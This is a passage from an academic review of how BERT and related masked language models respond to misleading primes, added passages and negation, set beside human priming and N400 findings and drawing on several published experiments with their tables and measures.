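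People make related mistakes, however. Lumen Learning's *States of Consciousness*, a psychology course page, asks readers to complete several sentences with the first word that comes to mind. The first four answers are "smoke", "broke", "joke" and "oak". The last question is what the white of an egg is called, and the page says most people answer "yolk". It gives no figures, and the trick relies on rhyme, speed and four questions in a row. Still, people get a fill-in-the-blank question wrong because of what came before it, even though they know the answer.

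Experiments on general knowledge found a similar effect. Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, describes work from 1993 in which the psychologists Kelley and Lindsay showed people possible answers before asking the questions. People recalled the primed answers faster and felt more confident about them.

Errors can also override what people know. Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013), in *Creating illusions of knowledge*, tested participants on general knowledge and two weeks later had them read stories containing errors, such as "Franklin invented the light bulb". On a later test, participants repeated errors from the stories even on questions they had previously answered correctly, including some they had answered with the highest confidence. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, explain that readers also often fail to notice when the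 Atlantic is called the largest ocean, even though they later show that they know it is the Pacific.

These experiments show that someone can have a fact in memory and still give a wrong answer after misleading input, so the same kind of error in a model is not enough to show that the fact is missing. The experiments are not equivalent to mispriming, however. A story states its error as part of the narrative, while "Prussia?" asserts nothing, and failing to notice an error is different from repeating it. The results also don't suggest that one misleading word would make people miss 60% of the questions they otherwise answer correctly.

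### Comparing related with unrelated words

Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, supplied part of the missing control. Kassner and Schütze had compared questions with and without a misprime, so they could not separate the effect of adding a word from the effect of its meaning. Misra and colleagues always put a word in front and changed only whether it was related to the target.

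The researchers took their words from the Semantic Priming Project, a database of experiments with 768 people. Each item is a triple of a target ("pilot"), a related prime ("airplane") and an unrelated prime ("table"). They removed items with incomplete data, targets missing from BERT's vocabulary, and triples for which they could not find suitable sentences, which left 2,112 of the original 3,322. They then masked the target in sentences from a collection of simple stories, which gave inputs like "airplane. I wanted to become a [MASK]." and "table. I wanted to become a [MASK]."

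They measured the effect of the prime with surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of a word's probability. A word with a probability of 50% has a surprisal of one bit, and a word with 25% has two bits. Facilitation is the surprisal of the target $T$ after the unrelated prime $U$ minus its surprisal after the related prime $R$, in the same sentence $C$:

$$F = \log_2 \frac{1}{P(T \mid U, C)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{P(T \mid R, C)} = \log_2 \frac{P(T \mid R, C)}{P(T \mid U, C)}$$

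Facilitation is one bit if the related prime doubles the target's probability compared with the unrelated one, and minus one bit if it halves the probability.

The constraint score measures how strongly a sentence limits what can fill its blank. Almost any object fits "He lost the [MASK] yesterday," while little else but a key fits "She opened the door using a [MASK]." The score is the probability of the model's top word for the sentence without a prime, averaged over BERT-base and BERT-large. Each triple came with ten sentences, one for every tenth of the scale from 0 to 1, and an eleventh that contains almost no information: "the last word of this sentence is [MASK]."

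Related primes helped most in the uninformative sentence, which constrained the blank least, especially when the prime and the missing word were synonyms, antonyms or members of the same category, such as "bed" and "sofa". As the constraint increased, related primes helped less in both models and for all ten types of word relation. The researchers concluded that BERT relies on a single related word mainly when the rest of the sentence gives little information about the blank. Humans also show less priming in sentences that strongly constrain the next word.

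Part of this decline occurs because a target's starting probability limits how much a related prime can raise it. If a target has a probability of 90% after the unrelated prime, a related prime can raise it to 100% at most, which is a facilitation of only 0.15 bits. A target that starts at 1% could gain more than six bits. This limit explains why positive values are small in constraining sentences, but it does not explain the negative values, which were common.

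One example is "dana was a young artist who spent many hours a day [MASK]". After the unrelated prime "champagne", BERT-large gave the target "painting" a probability of 79%. After the related prime "drawing", it gave "painting" 10% and "drawing" 88%. The surprisal of "painting" rose from 0.34 bits to 3.32, so the facilitation is about −3 bits. As with Cicero and Plato, the prime is itself a possible answer, and the model predicts it instead of the target.

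A misprime can also displace the expected word without becoming the answer itself. In "she cooked up some eggs, [MASK], and toast", BERT-large gave "bacon" a probability of 78% after "meteorite". After "pork", "bacon" was no longer among the top five words, which were "eggs" at 20%, followed by "potatoes", "tea", "pancakes" and "cheese". A drop in precision, as in the 2020 experiment, can't distinguish such cases from those in which the model repeats the misprime.

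Misra and colleagues also applied a stricter definition, under which a related word counts as priming only if the target is more probable after it than both after the unrelated word and with no prime. At the three highest of the ten constraint levels, BERT-base met both conditions in at most 49% of cases when the prime was a single word. Some of the failures may come from putting any extra word in front, because the second condition compares an input with a prime to one without. Comparing related with unrelated words avoids this problem, since both inputs have a prime.

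These results seem to conflict with the mispriming table because the two experiments measure different things. In the table, BERT-large was most robust on one-to-one relations such as capitals, where it can assign nearly all the probability to one answer. Misra and colleagues' test counts a fall in the target's probability from 95% to 70% as distraction, but the mispriming test does not count it as an error, because the target is still the top answer.

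Their finding that unrelated words did little harm also has to be reconciled with the 23% of correct answers that BERT-large lost to random misprimes. They based the parallel on individual examples in which the target remained the top prediction after an unrelated prime, so it does not show how often this happens. *Sorting through the noise* (2021) later tested models with inserted sentences and found that both the meaning and the position of distracting words affect which cues a model uses. Both factors also operate in versions A to D.

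### Adding a whole passage

A model that ignored everything before the question would never be misled by "Prussia?", but it also couldn't use an earlier passage that contains the answer. *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (Petroni, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) tested how added text can help or mislead a model by adding passages to LAMA questions from Google-RE, T-REx and SQuAD. Its printed examples put the passage after the question, where BERT can still use it.

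There were four kinds of passage. Relevant passages were the Wikipedia excerpts that come with the LAMA facts, and they often contain the answer. Retrieved passages were the first paragraphs that DrQA's search component found for the question. Generated passages were five sentences that a left-to-right model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote in response to the question. Misleading passages were relevant excerpts from a different question about the same relation with a different answer, so they often contained a plausible wrong answer, much like version B of the misprimes.

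| Passage | BERT-large, precision at 1 | Judged continuous with the question (T-REx) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | – |
| Misleading | 30.0% | 14.0% |
| Generated | 29.0% | 97.0% |
| Retrieved | 42.8% | 89.7% |
| Relevant | 63.6% | 94.5% |

The precision figures are averages weighted by the number of relations. Relevant passages more than doubled the score without any extra training. BERT-large could benefit from a passage that didn't state the answer. It first predicted that the astronomer Allan Sandage works in engineering, but after a retrieved paragraph about variable stars in another galaxy, it predicted "astronomy" with near certainty. Retrieved passages also sometimes led to wrong answers. Without a passage, the model correctly classed interleukin 6 among the "proteins", but it changed its answer to "insulin" after a paragraph about interleukin 6.

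The misleading passages lowered the score by only half a point, which seems hard to reconcile with version B. The main reason appears to be how Petroni and colleagues combined the passage and question. BERT can take its input as two segments, with a separator token between them and the tokens of each marked differently. For the figures in the table, they made the question one segment and the passage the other. When they joined the two in a single segment, the misleading passages lowered the score by 12.4 points, about 41% of its original value.

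The half-point drop is also a net figure. On T-REx, the misleading passages turned 3.7% of all answers from right to wrong and 3.3% from wrong to right. BERT-large had answered about 32% of these questions correctly, so it lost roughly one in nine of its correct answers, compared with almost half in version B. With a single segment, the model must have lost at least 41% of its correct answers, and more if any wrong answers became right.

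So a wrong answer in the same segment as the question lowers accuracy by a similar amount whether it appears as one word or within a passage, and putting the passage in its own segment prevents most of the drop. The comparison is approximate, because the passages are much longer than the misprimes and the question sets differ. Kassner and Schütze also did not report a version with the misprime in its own segment. But the comparison suggests that BERT-large's drop in accuracy depends heavily on whether the input marks the misleading text as separate, which has little to do with whether the model stored the fact.

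Petroni and colleagues propose that this protection comes from BERT's second training task, next sentence prediction, which required it to classify whether two segments were continuous text or the second was taken at random from elsewhere. A model trained on this task might learn to disregard the other segment when the two don't belong together. BERT-large classified most of the misleading passages as unrelated to the question, and the passages it rated more likely to belong with the question tended to change the probability of the right answer more. The results for generated passages fit this pattern. The model classified nearly all of them as continuous with the question, including irrelevant and false ones, and its precision fell by 1.5 points.

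This evidence is correlational, and a passage on the right topic would probably affect the answer more in any case. RoBERTa was trained without next sentence prediction. Misleading passages harmed it more than they harmed BERT, and separating them from the question helped it much less. However, RoBERTa also has no segment markings, only a token that marks the end of a sentence, and its training differed from BERT's in other ways. A cleaner test would train two models that differ only in whether they use next sentence prediction, and give both the same misleading passages.

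## Controlled sentence tests of negation

Negated LAMA results don't fully show why a model repeats an answer. BERT-large may have ignored the "not", or the template may read so badly with "not" added that no sensible answer stands out. Other researchers therefore used controlled sentences, which are short, follow a fixed pattern and often come in minimal pairs that differ only in the word under test. But some of these tests contain very few sentences, and several conclusions changed when later researchers added more sentences or better controls.

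### Robins, trees and smokers

Ettinger (2020), in *What BERT Is Not*, tested BERT-base and BERT-large on sentences from experiments on human readers. The simplest set has 18 nouns, such as "robin", "daisy" and "hammer". Each noun appears in an affirmative sentence, "A robin is a [MASK]", and a negated one, "A robin is not a [MASK]". Ettinger compared the probabilities of two words in the blank, which for the robin sentences were "bird" and "tree". A model passes the affirmative sentence if "bird" is more probable, and the negated sentence if "tree" is.

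Both models passed all 18 affirmative sentences and none of the negated ones.

A second set has 16 sentence frames that people had rated for how natural they sound with "not". One natural frame is "Most smokers find that quitting is (not) very [MASK]", with "difficult" and "easy" as the two words. A less natural one is "Vitamins and proteins are (not) very [MASK]", with "good" and "bad". The table shows how often each model preferred the word that makes the sentence true. The sentence counts for the second set are based on an assumed eight frames of each kind, which fits the published percentages.

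| Sentences | Number of each polarity | BERT-base, affirmative | BERT-base, negated | BERT-large, affirmative | BERT-large, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ("A robin is …") | 18 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Natural | 8 | 62.5% | 87.5% | 75% | 100% |
| Less natural | 8 | 75% | 0% | 75% | 0% |

The samples are small, so these percentages are imprecise. BERT-large's 100% on natural negated sentences is eight out of eight, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 100%. The interval for zero out of 18 is 0% to about 19%. But the difference between eight out of eight and zero out of eight is much too large to be chance, so BERT-large treats the two kinds of negated sentence differently.

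The 0% on the simple sentences can mislead, because the score compares only the two chosen words. If "not" lowered the probability of "bird" from 40% to 1% and raised that of "tree" from 0.01% to 0.1%, the model's predictions would have changed sharply in the right direction, but it would still fail because "bird" would remain more likely. People seldom write that a robin is not a tree, so learning to predict text does little to teach a model to rank "tree" above "bird".

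BERT-large's predictions still show a real failure. Its top five words for "A robin is a" were "bird", "robin", "person", "hunter" and "pigeon". For "A robin is not a", they were "robin", "bird", "penguin", "man" and "fly". "Penguin" is a sensible answer that the score doesn't count as correct, but the two words ranked above it make the sentence false. For "A daisy is not a", the top three were "daisy", "rose" and "flower".

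The results on natural sentences are stronger evidence that BERT-large responds to "not" than the percentages alone suggest. The model passed all eight negated frames and six of the affirmative ones, so its preference between the two words must have switched in six frames when "not" was added. Its preference also switched in two of the less natural frames, but there it preferred the false word both with and without "not".

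A preference for favorable adjectives after "isn't very" could produce much of this, since phrases like "isn't very good" are probably far more common than "isn't very bad". The favorable word makes the negated sentence true in the smoking example ("easy") but false in the vitamin example ("good"). This preference can't be the whole explanation if Ettinger's frames included natural sentences that the unfavorable word makes true, such as "scuba diving isn't very dangerous".

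Ettinger similarly attributed BERT's success on the natural sentences to how often such statements occur in the training text, rather than to naturalness itself. A model trained to predict words relies on the cues that predict them best, and "not" is often a poor cue because many different words can follow "A robin is not a".

### How people read "A robin is not a bird"

Ettinger chose these sentences because the human brain also initially responds to them as if "not" were missing. Scalp electrodes register a more negative voltage about 400 milliseconds after someone reads a word that fits its context badly, such as "socks" in "He spread the warm bread with socks". Researchers call this response the N400.

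Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983), in *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*, showed people sentences one part at a time ("A sparrow / is not / a vehicle") and had them judge whether each was true or false. Between about 250 and 450 milliseconds after the last part appeared, the voltage was more negative for false endings in affirmative sentences and for true endings in negated sentences. "Vehicle" therefore produced a more negative voltage than "bird" whether or not the sentence contained "not". Participants had less than a second for each judgment, according to *Dogs Cannot Bark*, a later study of brain responses to negated statements.

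Fischler and colleagues explained the result with a two-step account of negation. A reader who sees "A sparrow is not a vehicle" first considers whether a sparrow is a vehicle, and then denies it. The mismatch between "sparrow" and "vehicle" arises in the first step, before "not" takes effect. This account also fits older findings on response times. People respond more slowly to negated sentences than to affirmative ones. They also respond more slowly to true negated sentences than to false ones, while the reverse holds for affirmative sentences.

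The pattern also appears when people don't have to judge whether a sentence is true. *The Role of Predictability During Negation Processing in Truth-Value Judgment Tasks* describes an experiment in which people read a sentence such as "The star is not above the plus", saw a picture, and only had to say whether the sentence had mentioned the two objects in the picture. They answered faster after a false negated sentence than after a true one.

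Results on negation depend considerably on context. Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, argued that earlier studies had confused whether a statement is true with whether anyone would naturally say it. *Contrary to Expectations*, a study of how context affects negation, explains that "not" is natural when it rejects something that might plausibly have been true. For example, it is natural to say that scuba diving is not dangerous, because someone might think it is, but odd to say the same of bulletproof vests, because hardly anyone would think they are dangerous.

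*Additional example sentences for Nieuwland & Kuperberg* lists "Traveling in Baghdad isn't very safe because of the war" as a natural negated sentence. The false version replaces "safe" with "dangerous". In natural negated sentences, the false word caused a larger N400 than the true word, just as in affirmative sentences. This difference disappeared in less natural negated sentences.

The N400 and BERT's predictions are broadly similar. Both reflect the association between "robin" and "bird" in simple sentences, and both respond to truth in natural negated ones. The people in these experiments knew that robins are birds, and that knowledge is probably part of why "bird" seemed to fit after "A robin is not a". The same response in BERT is therefore not evidence that it lacks the fact.

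The resemblance doesn't make BERT's answers correct, though. The N400 occurs partway through understanding a sentence, and the participants still had to take "not" into account before answering. BERT's prediction is its final output, and "not" is available to it in every layer. The brain studies also recorded how people responded to a word on a screen, while BERT had to supply the word. None measured what people would write after "A robin is not a" without time pressure.

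### From 18 pairs to 770

Researchers still worry about using small sets of sentences borrowed from human experiments. *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story* (Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky, 2023) enlarged Ettinger's simple set in two ways and tested 22 models. *Unpredictable But Expected* (2026) enlarges other such sets for the same reason.

Shivagunde and colleagues built the first enlarged set by filling the pattern "A robin is a bird" / "A robin is not a tree" with words from published lists of categories and their members, which gave 770 pairs. For the second set, they gave GPT-3, a large left-to-right model, four examples at a time and had it write new pairs. It produced 12,000 sentences. They discarded 87.5% of these, mostly duplicates, which left 750 pairs.

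Their measure of negation was "sensitivity", the share of pairs for which adding "not" changes the top answer, or 100% minus top-answer overlap. The table gives results for some of the models.

| Model | Original 18 pairs | 770 template pairs | 750 GPT-3 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 16.7% | 53.5% | 35.9% |
| BERT-large | 33.3% | 53.5% | 40.3% |
| RoBERTa-base | 66.7% | 64.4% | 71.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 50.0% | 64.5% | 69.5% |
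| GPT-2, largest version | 44.4% | 59.0% | 71.9% |
| GPT-3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Most models changed their answers more often on the larger sets, and Shivagunde and colleagues suggested that small test sets may have skewed earlier findings. The evidence of a difference between the sets is weak for BERT-large. It scored 33.3% on the original set, or six pairs out of 18, and the 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 59% includes both of its later scores. BERT-base scored three out of 18, with an interval of about 4% to 41%, which includes its score on the GPT-3 pairs but not its 53.5% on the template pairs.

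Sensitivity has the same flaw as overlap, since a changed answer can still be false. When "not" was added to "A robin is a", BERT-large's top word changed from "bird" to "robin", which counts as sensitivity to negation. For the same reason, BERT-large can score 33% on sensitivity and 0% on Ettinger's comparison with the same nouns. The larger study did not repeat that comparison, so its results are no reason to revise the 0%. They show that the models rarely ignore "not" altogether, which agrees with BERT-large's overlap of about 42% on negated LAMA.

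(One figure is probably a mistake. The large version of T5, a model that reads a text and writes a new one, has a sensitivity of 0.0% on the GPT-3 pairs. The next smaller and next larger versions have 33.5% and 70.0%.)

The larger sets changed the results for affirmative sentences more clearly. BERT-large had the correct category among its top five words for all 18 of Ettinger's sentences, but for only 65.1% of the template sentences and 53.8% of the GPT-3 ones. The new sentences are also harder for people, or at least less predictable. Two annotators who completed samples of 100 sentences with a single word gave the expected word 58.5% of the time for the template sentences and 45.5% for the GPT-3 ones. BERT-large's top word was the expected one for 34.2% and 22.8%, respectively. Many of the answers counted as errors could still be true, since a robin, for example, is an animal as well as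 a bird.

Shivagunde and colleagues also calculated statistical power, the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists. The difference here was between the two best models' accuracy on affirmative sentences, so the figures don't measure the strength of Ettinger's result. Power was 0.01 for the original set, because several models score 100% on its 18 affirmative sentences, which leaves almost no difference to detect. It was 1.00 for the GPT-3 pairs. A larger set was not enough by itself, since power was only 0.04 for the 770 template pairs.

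### Sentences that supply their own facts

Adding more test sentences like "A robin is not a [MASK]" can't remove a basic difficulty, because the model has learned in training that robins are birds. Kletz and colleagues suggest that this stored fact may outweigh the "not", while Gubelmann and Handschuh blame the lack of context around isolated sentences. To address both objections, a test should supply its own information in a preceding sentence, so that the right answer depends on that sentence and not on knowledge of the world.

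Gubelmann and Handschuh wrote two-sentence items such as "Jessica is an architect who doesn't like to sail. However ..." A model can't know from its training text whether this Jessica likes sailing. The only clearly wrong answer is "sail", and the error rate is how often a model gives it.

The test sentences combined 200 first names with 91 professions. The verbs came from each model's own predictions for a neutral sentence, such as "Jessica is a printer and she likes to [MASK]", using either its first prediction or one much further down its list. RoBERTa-large's first prediction for that sentence was "draw", with a probability of 21%. The test would then state that Jessica doesn't like to draw and check whether the model still predicted "draw".

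Almost all the models repeated the verb less often after a negated first sentence than after an affirmative one. The best model was a RoBERTa-large that the researchers had trained further on more than 300,000 Wikipedia sentences containing negation. It repeated the verb in about 8% of negated items and 52% of affirmative ones. Gubelmann and Handschuh concluded that this model understands negation.

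The 8% is an average over easy and hard verbs, and a verb is easier to avoid when the model was unlikely to predict it anyway. The error rate was almost 14% when the verb was the model's top prediction and below 3% for lower-ranked verbs. The difference was even greater for a BERT-large with the same extra training, at almost 40% against about 2%.

Gubelmann and Handschuh also tried to mislead the models, in a way that resembles mispriming, by inserting sentences such as "Of course, many people like to sail" between the two parts. The retrained RoBERTa-large still gave the forbidden verb in no more than 12% of cases. A sentence about the day of the week and the weather raised the figure to 30%, even though it mentioned no competing activity.

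Another variant switched to a different person in the second half, as in "Peter doesn't like to sail, but Cleopatra does like to [MASK]." Here "sail" is a good answer. The RoBERTa models repeated the first verb about 86% of the time, so they were evidently not just avoiding any verb that had appeared near a "not".

### Changing only the "not"

Kletz and colleagues tried to replicate these results and found that the affirmative and negated items differed in more than negation. In the affirmative items, somebody "tries to" sail "as often as possible", while in the negated ones she "doesn't like to". Some affirmative items continued with "So", and some negated ones with "However". The words "does" and "really" also appeared in different combinations. Any of these differences could change how often a model repeats the verb.

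The results changed a lot when Kletz and colleagues removed "So" and "However", used only each model's first-choice verbs, and systematically varied "does" and "really". The table gives the share of items in which the model repeated the verb, which is an error after a negated first sentence.

| Second sentence | BERT-large, affirmative | BERT-large, negated | RoBERTa-large, affirmative | RoBERTa-large, negated |
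|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes to … | 24.6% | 3.3% | 44.2% | 27.3% |
| She does like to … | 91.8% | 58.3% | 31.8% | 25.1% |
| She really likes to … | 99.6% | 73.6% | 94.1% | 25.3% |
| She really does like to … | 100% | 96.3% | 99.8% | 55.9% |

With the plainest wording, BERT-large makes the error in only 3.3% of cases, but adding "really does" raises this to 96.3%, although the sentence contradicts the verb just as firmly. The low figure is limited evidence that the model understands negation, since it repeated the verb in only a quarter of the affirmative items.

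Their own test starts from affirmative items that all follow one pattern, such as "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to [MASK]." They kept an item only if the model's top answer was the verb from the first sentence, so every model started with a repetition rate of 100%. They then changed one or two words and measured the drop, the percentage of items in which the model no longer repeated the verb. There were about 360,000 items for each model except RoBERTa-large, which had about 108,000.

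| First sentence | Second sentence | Is "smoke" ruled out? | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| likes to smoke | isn't happy to … | yes | 3.6 | 44.7 | 27.7 | 64.7 |
| doesn't like to smoke | is happy to … | yes | 1.2 | 16.5 | 66.9 | 82.8 |
| doesn't like to smoke | isn't happy to … | no | 1.5 | 9.7 | 12.1 | 43.5 |
| likes to smoke | is very happy to … | no | 25.5 | 42.9 | 23.3 | 26.0 |

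A model that handled negation perfectly would have drops of 100 in the first two rows and low ones in the last two.

The "very" row is the most useful part of the design because a drop after "not" proves little by itself. As in the mispriming experiment, a rate that starts at 100% can only fall. "Very" is a small word in the same position as "not", but adding it should not change the prediction of "smoke". Any drop it causes therefore measures how unstable the prediction already was.

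BERT-base fails completely by this standard. Adding "very" changed its answer in a quarter of the items, and adding "not" in fewer than one in twenty-five. BERT-large's drop of 44.7 looks respectable until one compares it with the 42.9 for "very". RoBERTa-base passes when the negation is in the first sentence, but hardly when it is in the second. (The paper's prose gives a lower figure for the first case than its table, 46.7 instead of 66.9. Either is well above the drop for "very".)

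Only RoBERTa-large has drops far above the "very" control in both cases, but it still predicted the forbidden verb in about 35% of items with the negation in the second sentence and 17% with it in the first. Its drop with two negations is also substantial, at 43.5. A new verb is not an error there, since a dancer who doesn't like to smoke may be unhappy to do many other things. But the size of the drop suggests that part of RoBERTa-large's success comes from a general tendency to stop predicting a verb when there is a "not" nearby, whether or not the two sentences conflict.

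A further control tested whether the model connects the negation with the right person. Kletz and colleagues replaced "she" with either the name from the first sentence or a different one. If Joyce doesn't like to smoke, we can't infer anything about Janet. When only the first sentence contained "not", RoBERTa-large's drop was 64.1 for the same name and 1.9 for a different name of the same gender. This is strong evidence that the model did more than react to a "not" in the text.

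However, when the name was repeated, the drop with "not" in the second sentence fell from 64.7 to 28.9, not far above the 17.3 for "very". RoBERTa-base's drops fell to 3.9 and 12.6. Two sentences in a row about "Judith" are slightly unnatural, and the printed examples of this control end in "really likes to" instead of "is happy to". Since "really" had strongly encouraged repetition in the replication, the new wording may account for some of the decline.

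### What the stored facts explain

RoBERTa-large handles "not" much better when no stored fact competes with it. The model probably repeats most of its correct answers when the T-REx questions are negated, but it avoids the forbidden verb in most of the self-contained items, even though the verb appears in the input, which would normally make a model more likely to predict it. We would expect this pattern if facts learned in training can override a "not" that the model otherwise takes into account.

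Ettinger's frequency explanation would also predict this contrast, without assuming that stored facts play a role. "Doesn't like to" is an ordinary phrase, and stories and biographies that use it often go on to say what the person does like, whereas a sentence saying that Havana is not the capital of Cuba is rare. To separate the two explanations, one would need to use the same words to negate facts the model has learned and facts given only in its input.

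BERT-base repeats the forbidden verb in over 96% of items in the self-contained test. BERT-large does better, but its improvement can't be clearly attributed to the word "not". The test doesn't rely on stored facts, so competition from them can't explain these failures, and BERT probably handles negation poorly in general. Kassner and Schütze's negated questions thus exposed a real weakness in the BERT models that isn't limited to questions about facts.

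### Traces of "not" inside the network

Hande Celikkanat and colleagues found in 2020 that the word "not" clearly affects BERT's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token. They trained simple classifiers on the representation of a verb, its subject or its object, and these predicted with high accuracy whether the verb was negated. A weak effect of "not" on the representations therefore does not explain BERT's failures.

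Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2023), in *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*, extended this to other words. They took 80,000 sentences, half of them containing exactly one "not", and picked one token at random from each, excluding "not" itself and auxiliary verbs that would give the answer away. A classifier then had to determine from that token's representation alone whether the sentence contained "not". Its accuracy was 74.3% for BERT-base, 73.1% for BERT-large, 72.1% for RoBERTa-base and 76.6% for RoBERTa-large, compared with 50% for guessing.

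The information was slightly easier to recover from words in the part of the sentence that "not" applies to. Accuracy for these words was about three percentage points higher than for other words at the same distance from "not". The researchers repeated the experiment on RoBERTa-large with "house", "often", "big" and "wrote" in place of "not". Accuracy was between 75% and 81%, and it was again higher for words in the same clause. The network seems to spread information about any word through its clause, so the result for "not" is weak evidence that the models represent which words a negation affects.

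A second experiment tested a grammatical effect of negation. English speakers say "Sam didn't find any books" but not "Sam found any books". The researchers masked words like "any" and "some" and trained a classifier to tell from another token which of the two types was missing. Accuracy was lower than in the first experiment, ranging from 56.6% for RoBERTa-base to 68.6% for RoBERTa-large. In sentences with "not" and a word like "any", accuracy was again higher for tokens within the reach of the negation than for those outside it, by 8.7 points for RoBERTa-large and 7.4 for BERT-base.

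BERT-base's representations reveal the presence of "not" almost as well as RoBERTa-large's do, but "not" hardly changes which verb BERT-base predicts in the self-contained test.

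## What changes when models are trained on negation

BERT's trouble with "not" could come from its training text or its training task. Several research groups changed one or the other and checked whether the failure disappeared.

### How rare are negated sentences?

Kassner and Schütze suspected that negated sentences are much less common in training text than positive ones. They also thought the training objective makes the problem worse, because it leads a model to fill a blank with whatever fits similar sentences in its training text. If the sentence most similar to "Havana is not the capital of [MASK]" is "Havana is the capital of Cuba", the model will predict "Cuba".

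The word "not" is fairly common. In *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) used a program to detect negation in several large collections of English. They found it in 8.69% of sentences from Wikipedia, 28.45% from books and between 27% and 30% from conversations. BERT's training text was about three quarters Wikipedia and one quarter books, so at these rates roughly one sentence in seven would have contained a negation.

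Negated statements of general fact are probably much rarer. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2023) call this "negation reporting bias" in *Say What You Mean!* and name it as one cause of errors in larger models. Their example is "lions don't live in the ocean", which is true but people seldom have a reason to write it.

The two parts of Kassner and Schütze's explanation lead to different predictions. If a model fails only because negated sentences are rare in its training data, it should handle "not" well after training on equal numbers of positive and negated sentences. If it fails because it reuses answers from similar sentences, equal numbers may not help.

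### Equal numbers of positive and negated sentences

Kassner and Schütze tested this by training BERT-base from scratch on an artificial corpus with 200 subjects and 20 adjectives. The adjectives formed 10 pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad". They divided the subjects into 10 groups of 20 and decided which adjectives were true of each group. If "good" was true of a group, the corpus could contain "$x$ is good" and "$x$ is not bad" for every subject $x$ in that group.

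For 70% of the subjects, the training text contained all the true sentences, positive and negated. For the other 30%, it contained only the positive sentences or only the negated ones, and the test used the missing kind. For example, the model might train on "$x$ is good" and then have to complete "$x$ is not [MASK]".

BERT could have worked out the answer by learning either that "good" and "not bad" go together or that subjects in the same group share their adjectives. It did neither reliably. Its accuracy was 0.9 on sentences from the training text and 0.2 on sentences missing from it. These figures were the same for positive and negated sentences, so the model's difficulty was not specific to "not".

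The paper's appendix gives a different test accuracy for the missing sentences, around 0.5, and describes this as no better than random guessing because half of the adjectives are true of any subject. If an answer counts as correct when it makes the sentence true, a model that picks adjectives at random will score 0.5, so a score of 0.2 would mean that BERT preferred false answers. This would happen if BERT often completed "$x$ is not [MASK]" with "good" because it had learned "$x$ is good", the borrowing that Kassner and Schütze describe. A score of 0.5 would show only that BERT had learned nothing useful about the missing sentences.

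Either way, equal numbers were not enough, but this is weak evidence about real text. If one adjective from each pair was true of each group, the training text had only 3,400 different sentences, and BERT went through it 2,000 times. A network as large as BERT-base can easily memorize that many short sentences, so learning a rule would have helped it little in training. Negation in real text is also far more varied, and the surrounding text often gives a reason for the "not".

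Kassner and Schütze then trained BERT further (fine-tuned it) to label sentences as true or false, making the false sentences by inserting or removing "not". Accuracy rose to 1.0, even on sentences it had not seen. BERT's design therefore doesn't prevent it from learning how "not" affects truth. But labeling differs from filling a blank because it has only two possible answers and its training examples include false statements labeled as false, which are rare in ordinary text. The perfect score doesn't show that the fine-tuned model would fill blanks correctly.

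### Learning pairs of opposites

Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, tested negation on a larger artificial corpus, as one of six logical rules that BERT might learn from text. The corpus used made-up names for 5,000 entities, 500 relations and 1,000 attributes, and every attribute had an opposite. The rule was

$$(e, r, a) \iff (e, \text{not } r, b)$$

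where $e$ is an entity, $r$ a relation and $b$ the opposite of $a$. For example, "Jupiter is big" goes with "Jupiter is not small". The training text contained one half of every pair of facts and 90% of the other halves. The remaining 10% were the test. To answer a test question, the model had to recall the matching fact from training and apply the rule to it, because the input did not repeat that fact.

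BERT completed 99.98% of the training facts correctly but only 20.54% of the test facts. It scored much higher on four of the other rules, with 98.28% for relations that mean the same thing and 80.53% for implications such as "a dog is a mammal, so it has hair".

Kassner and colleagues attributed the low score to the number of opposites the model had to learn. When they cut the attributes from 1,000 to 125, precision on the test facts rose to 91%. If the number of examples stayed the same, each pair of opposites would have appeared about eight times as often.

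This result weakens the conclusion that BERT can learn negation only from labeled examples. Here it learned to apply a rule about opposites to new facts just by predicting masked words. The number of opposites can't explain why it failed on the earlier corpus, which had only 10 pairs. The smaller amount of text and the size of the network may be part of the reason. Kassner and colleagues got their best result on negation with four layers instead of BERT-base's twelve.

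Kassner and colleagues also tested whether BERT had learned anything more general than pairs of opposites. They added random facts to the training text, with or without "not", using attributes that had no opposite. After training, they inserted "not" into these facts or removed it. BERT predicted the same attribute with and without "not" in 38% of cases. They concluded that it had learned which words go together as opposites but had no general concept of negation.

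That conclusion may be too strong, because for attributes with no opposite, the corpus contained no evidence that a fact and its negation can't both be true. The researchers raise a similar objection to their own test of symmetric relations, where BERT's training data contained no evidence that some relations are not symmetric.

The researchers also trained a single-layer BERT on more facts than it could store. It learned about 80% of the facts that appeared 100 times and almost none of those that appeared fewer than 15 times. A model is therefore unlikely to memorize a negated fact that its training text states only once or twice. However, a similar model learned facts that fitted a general pattern after seeing them once.

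### Making the forbidden word less likely

Retraining an existing model is a more practical approach. Hosseini and colleagues took the ordinary BERT-base and trained it further on pairs of sentences like these:

- Humans have a rational soul.
- Humans do not have a rational [MASK].

If the first sentence is true, "soul" makes the second one false. Normal training raises the probability of the masked word. Unlikelihood training lowers it, by penalizing the model according to the formula

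$$L_{UL} = -\log\bigl(1 - p(x_u \mid x_{1:T})\bigr)$$

Here $x_u$ is the unwanted word, "soul", and $x_{1:T}$ is the whole input, including the first sentence. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 2.3 if the model gives "soul" a probability of 90%, and about 0.1 if the probability is 10%.

The first sentence is included because the pairs came from Wikipedia, and many of its sentences can't be judged true or false in isolation. For instance, a reader can't tell whether "He did not advocate navigational improvements on the Sangamon River" is false without knowing who "he" is. A program negated the sentences using grammatical rules, and a native speaker judged 94 of 100 sampled negations to be correct.

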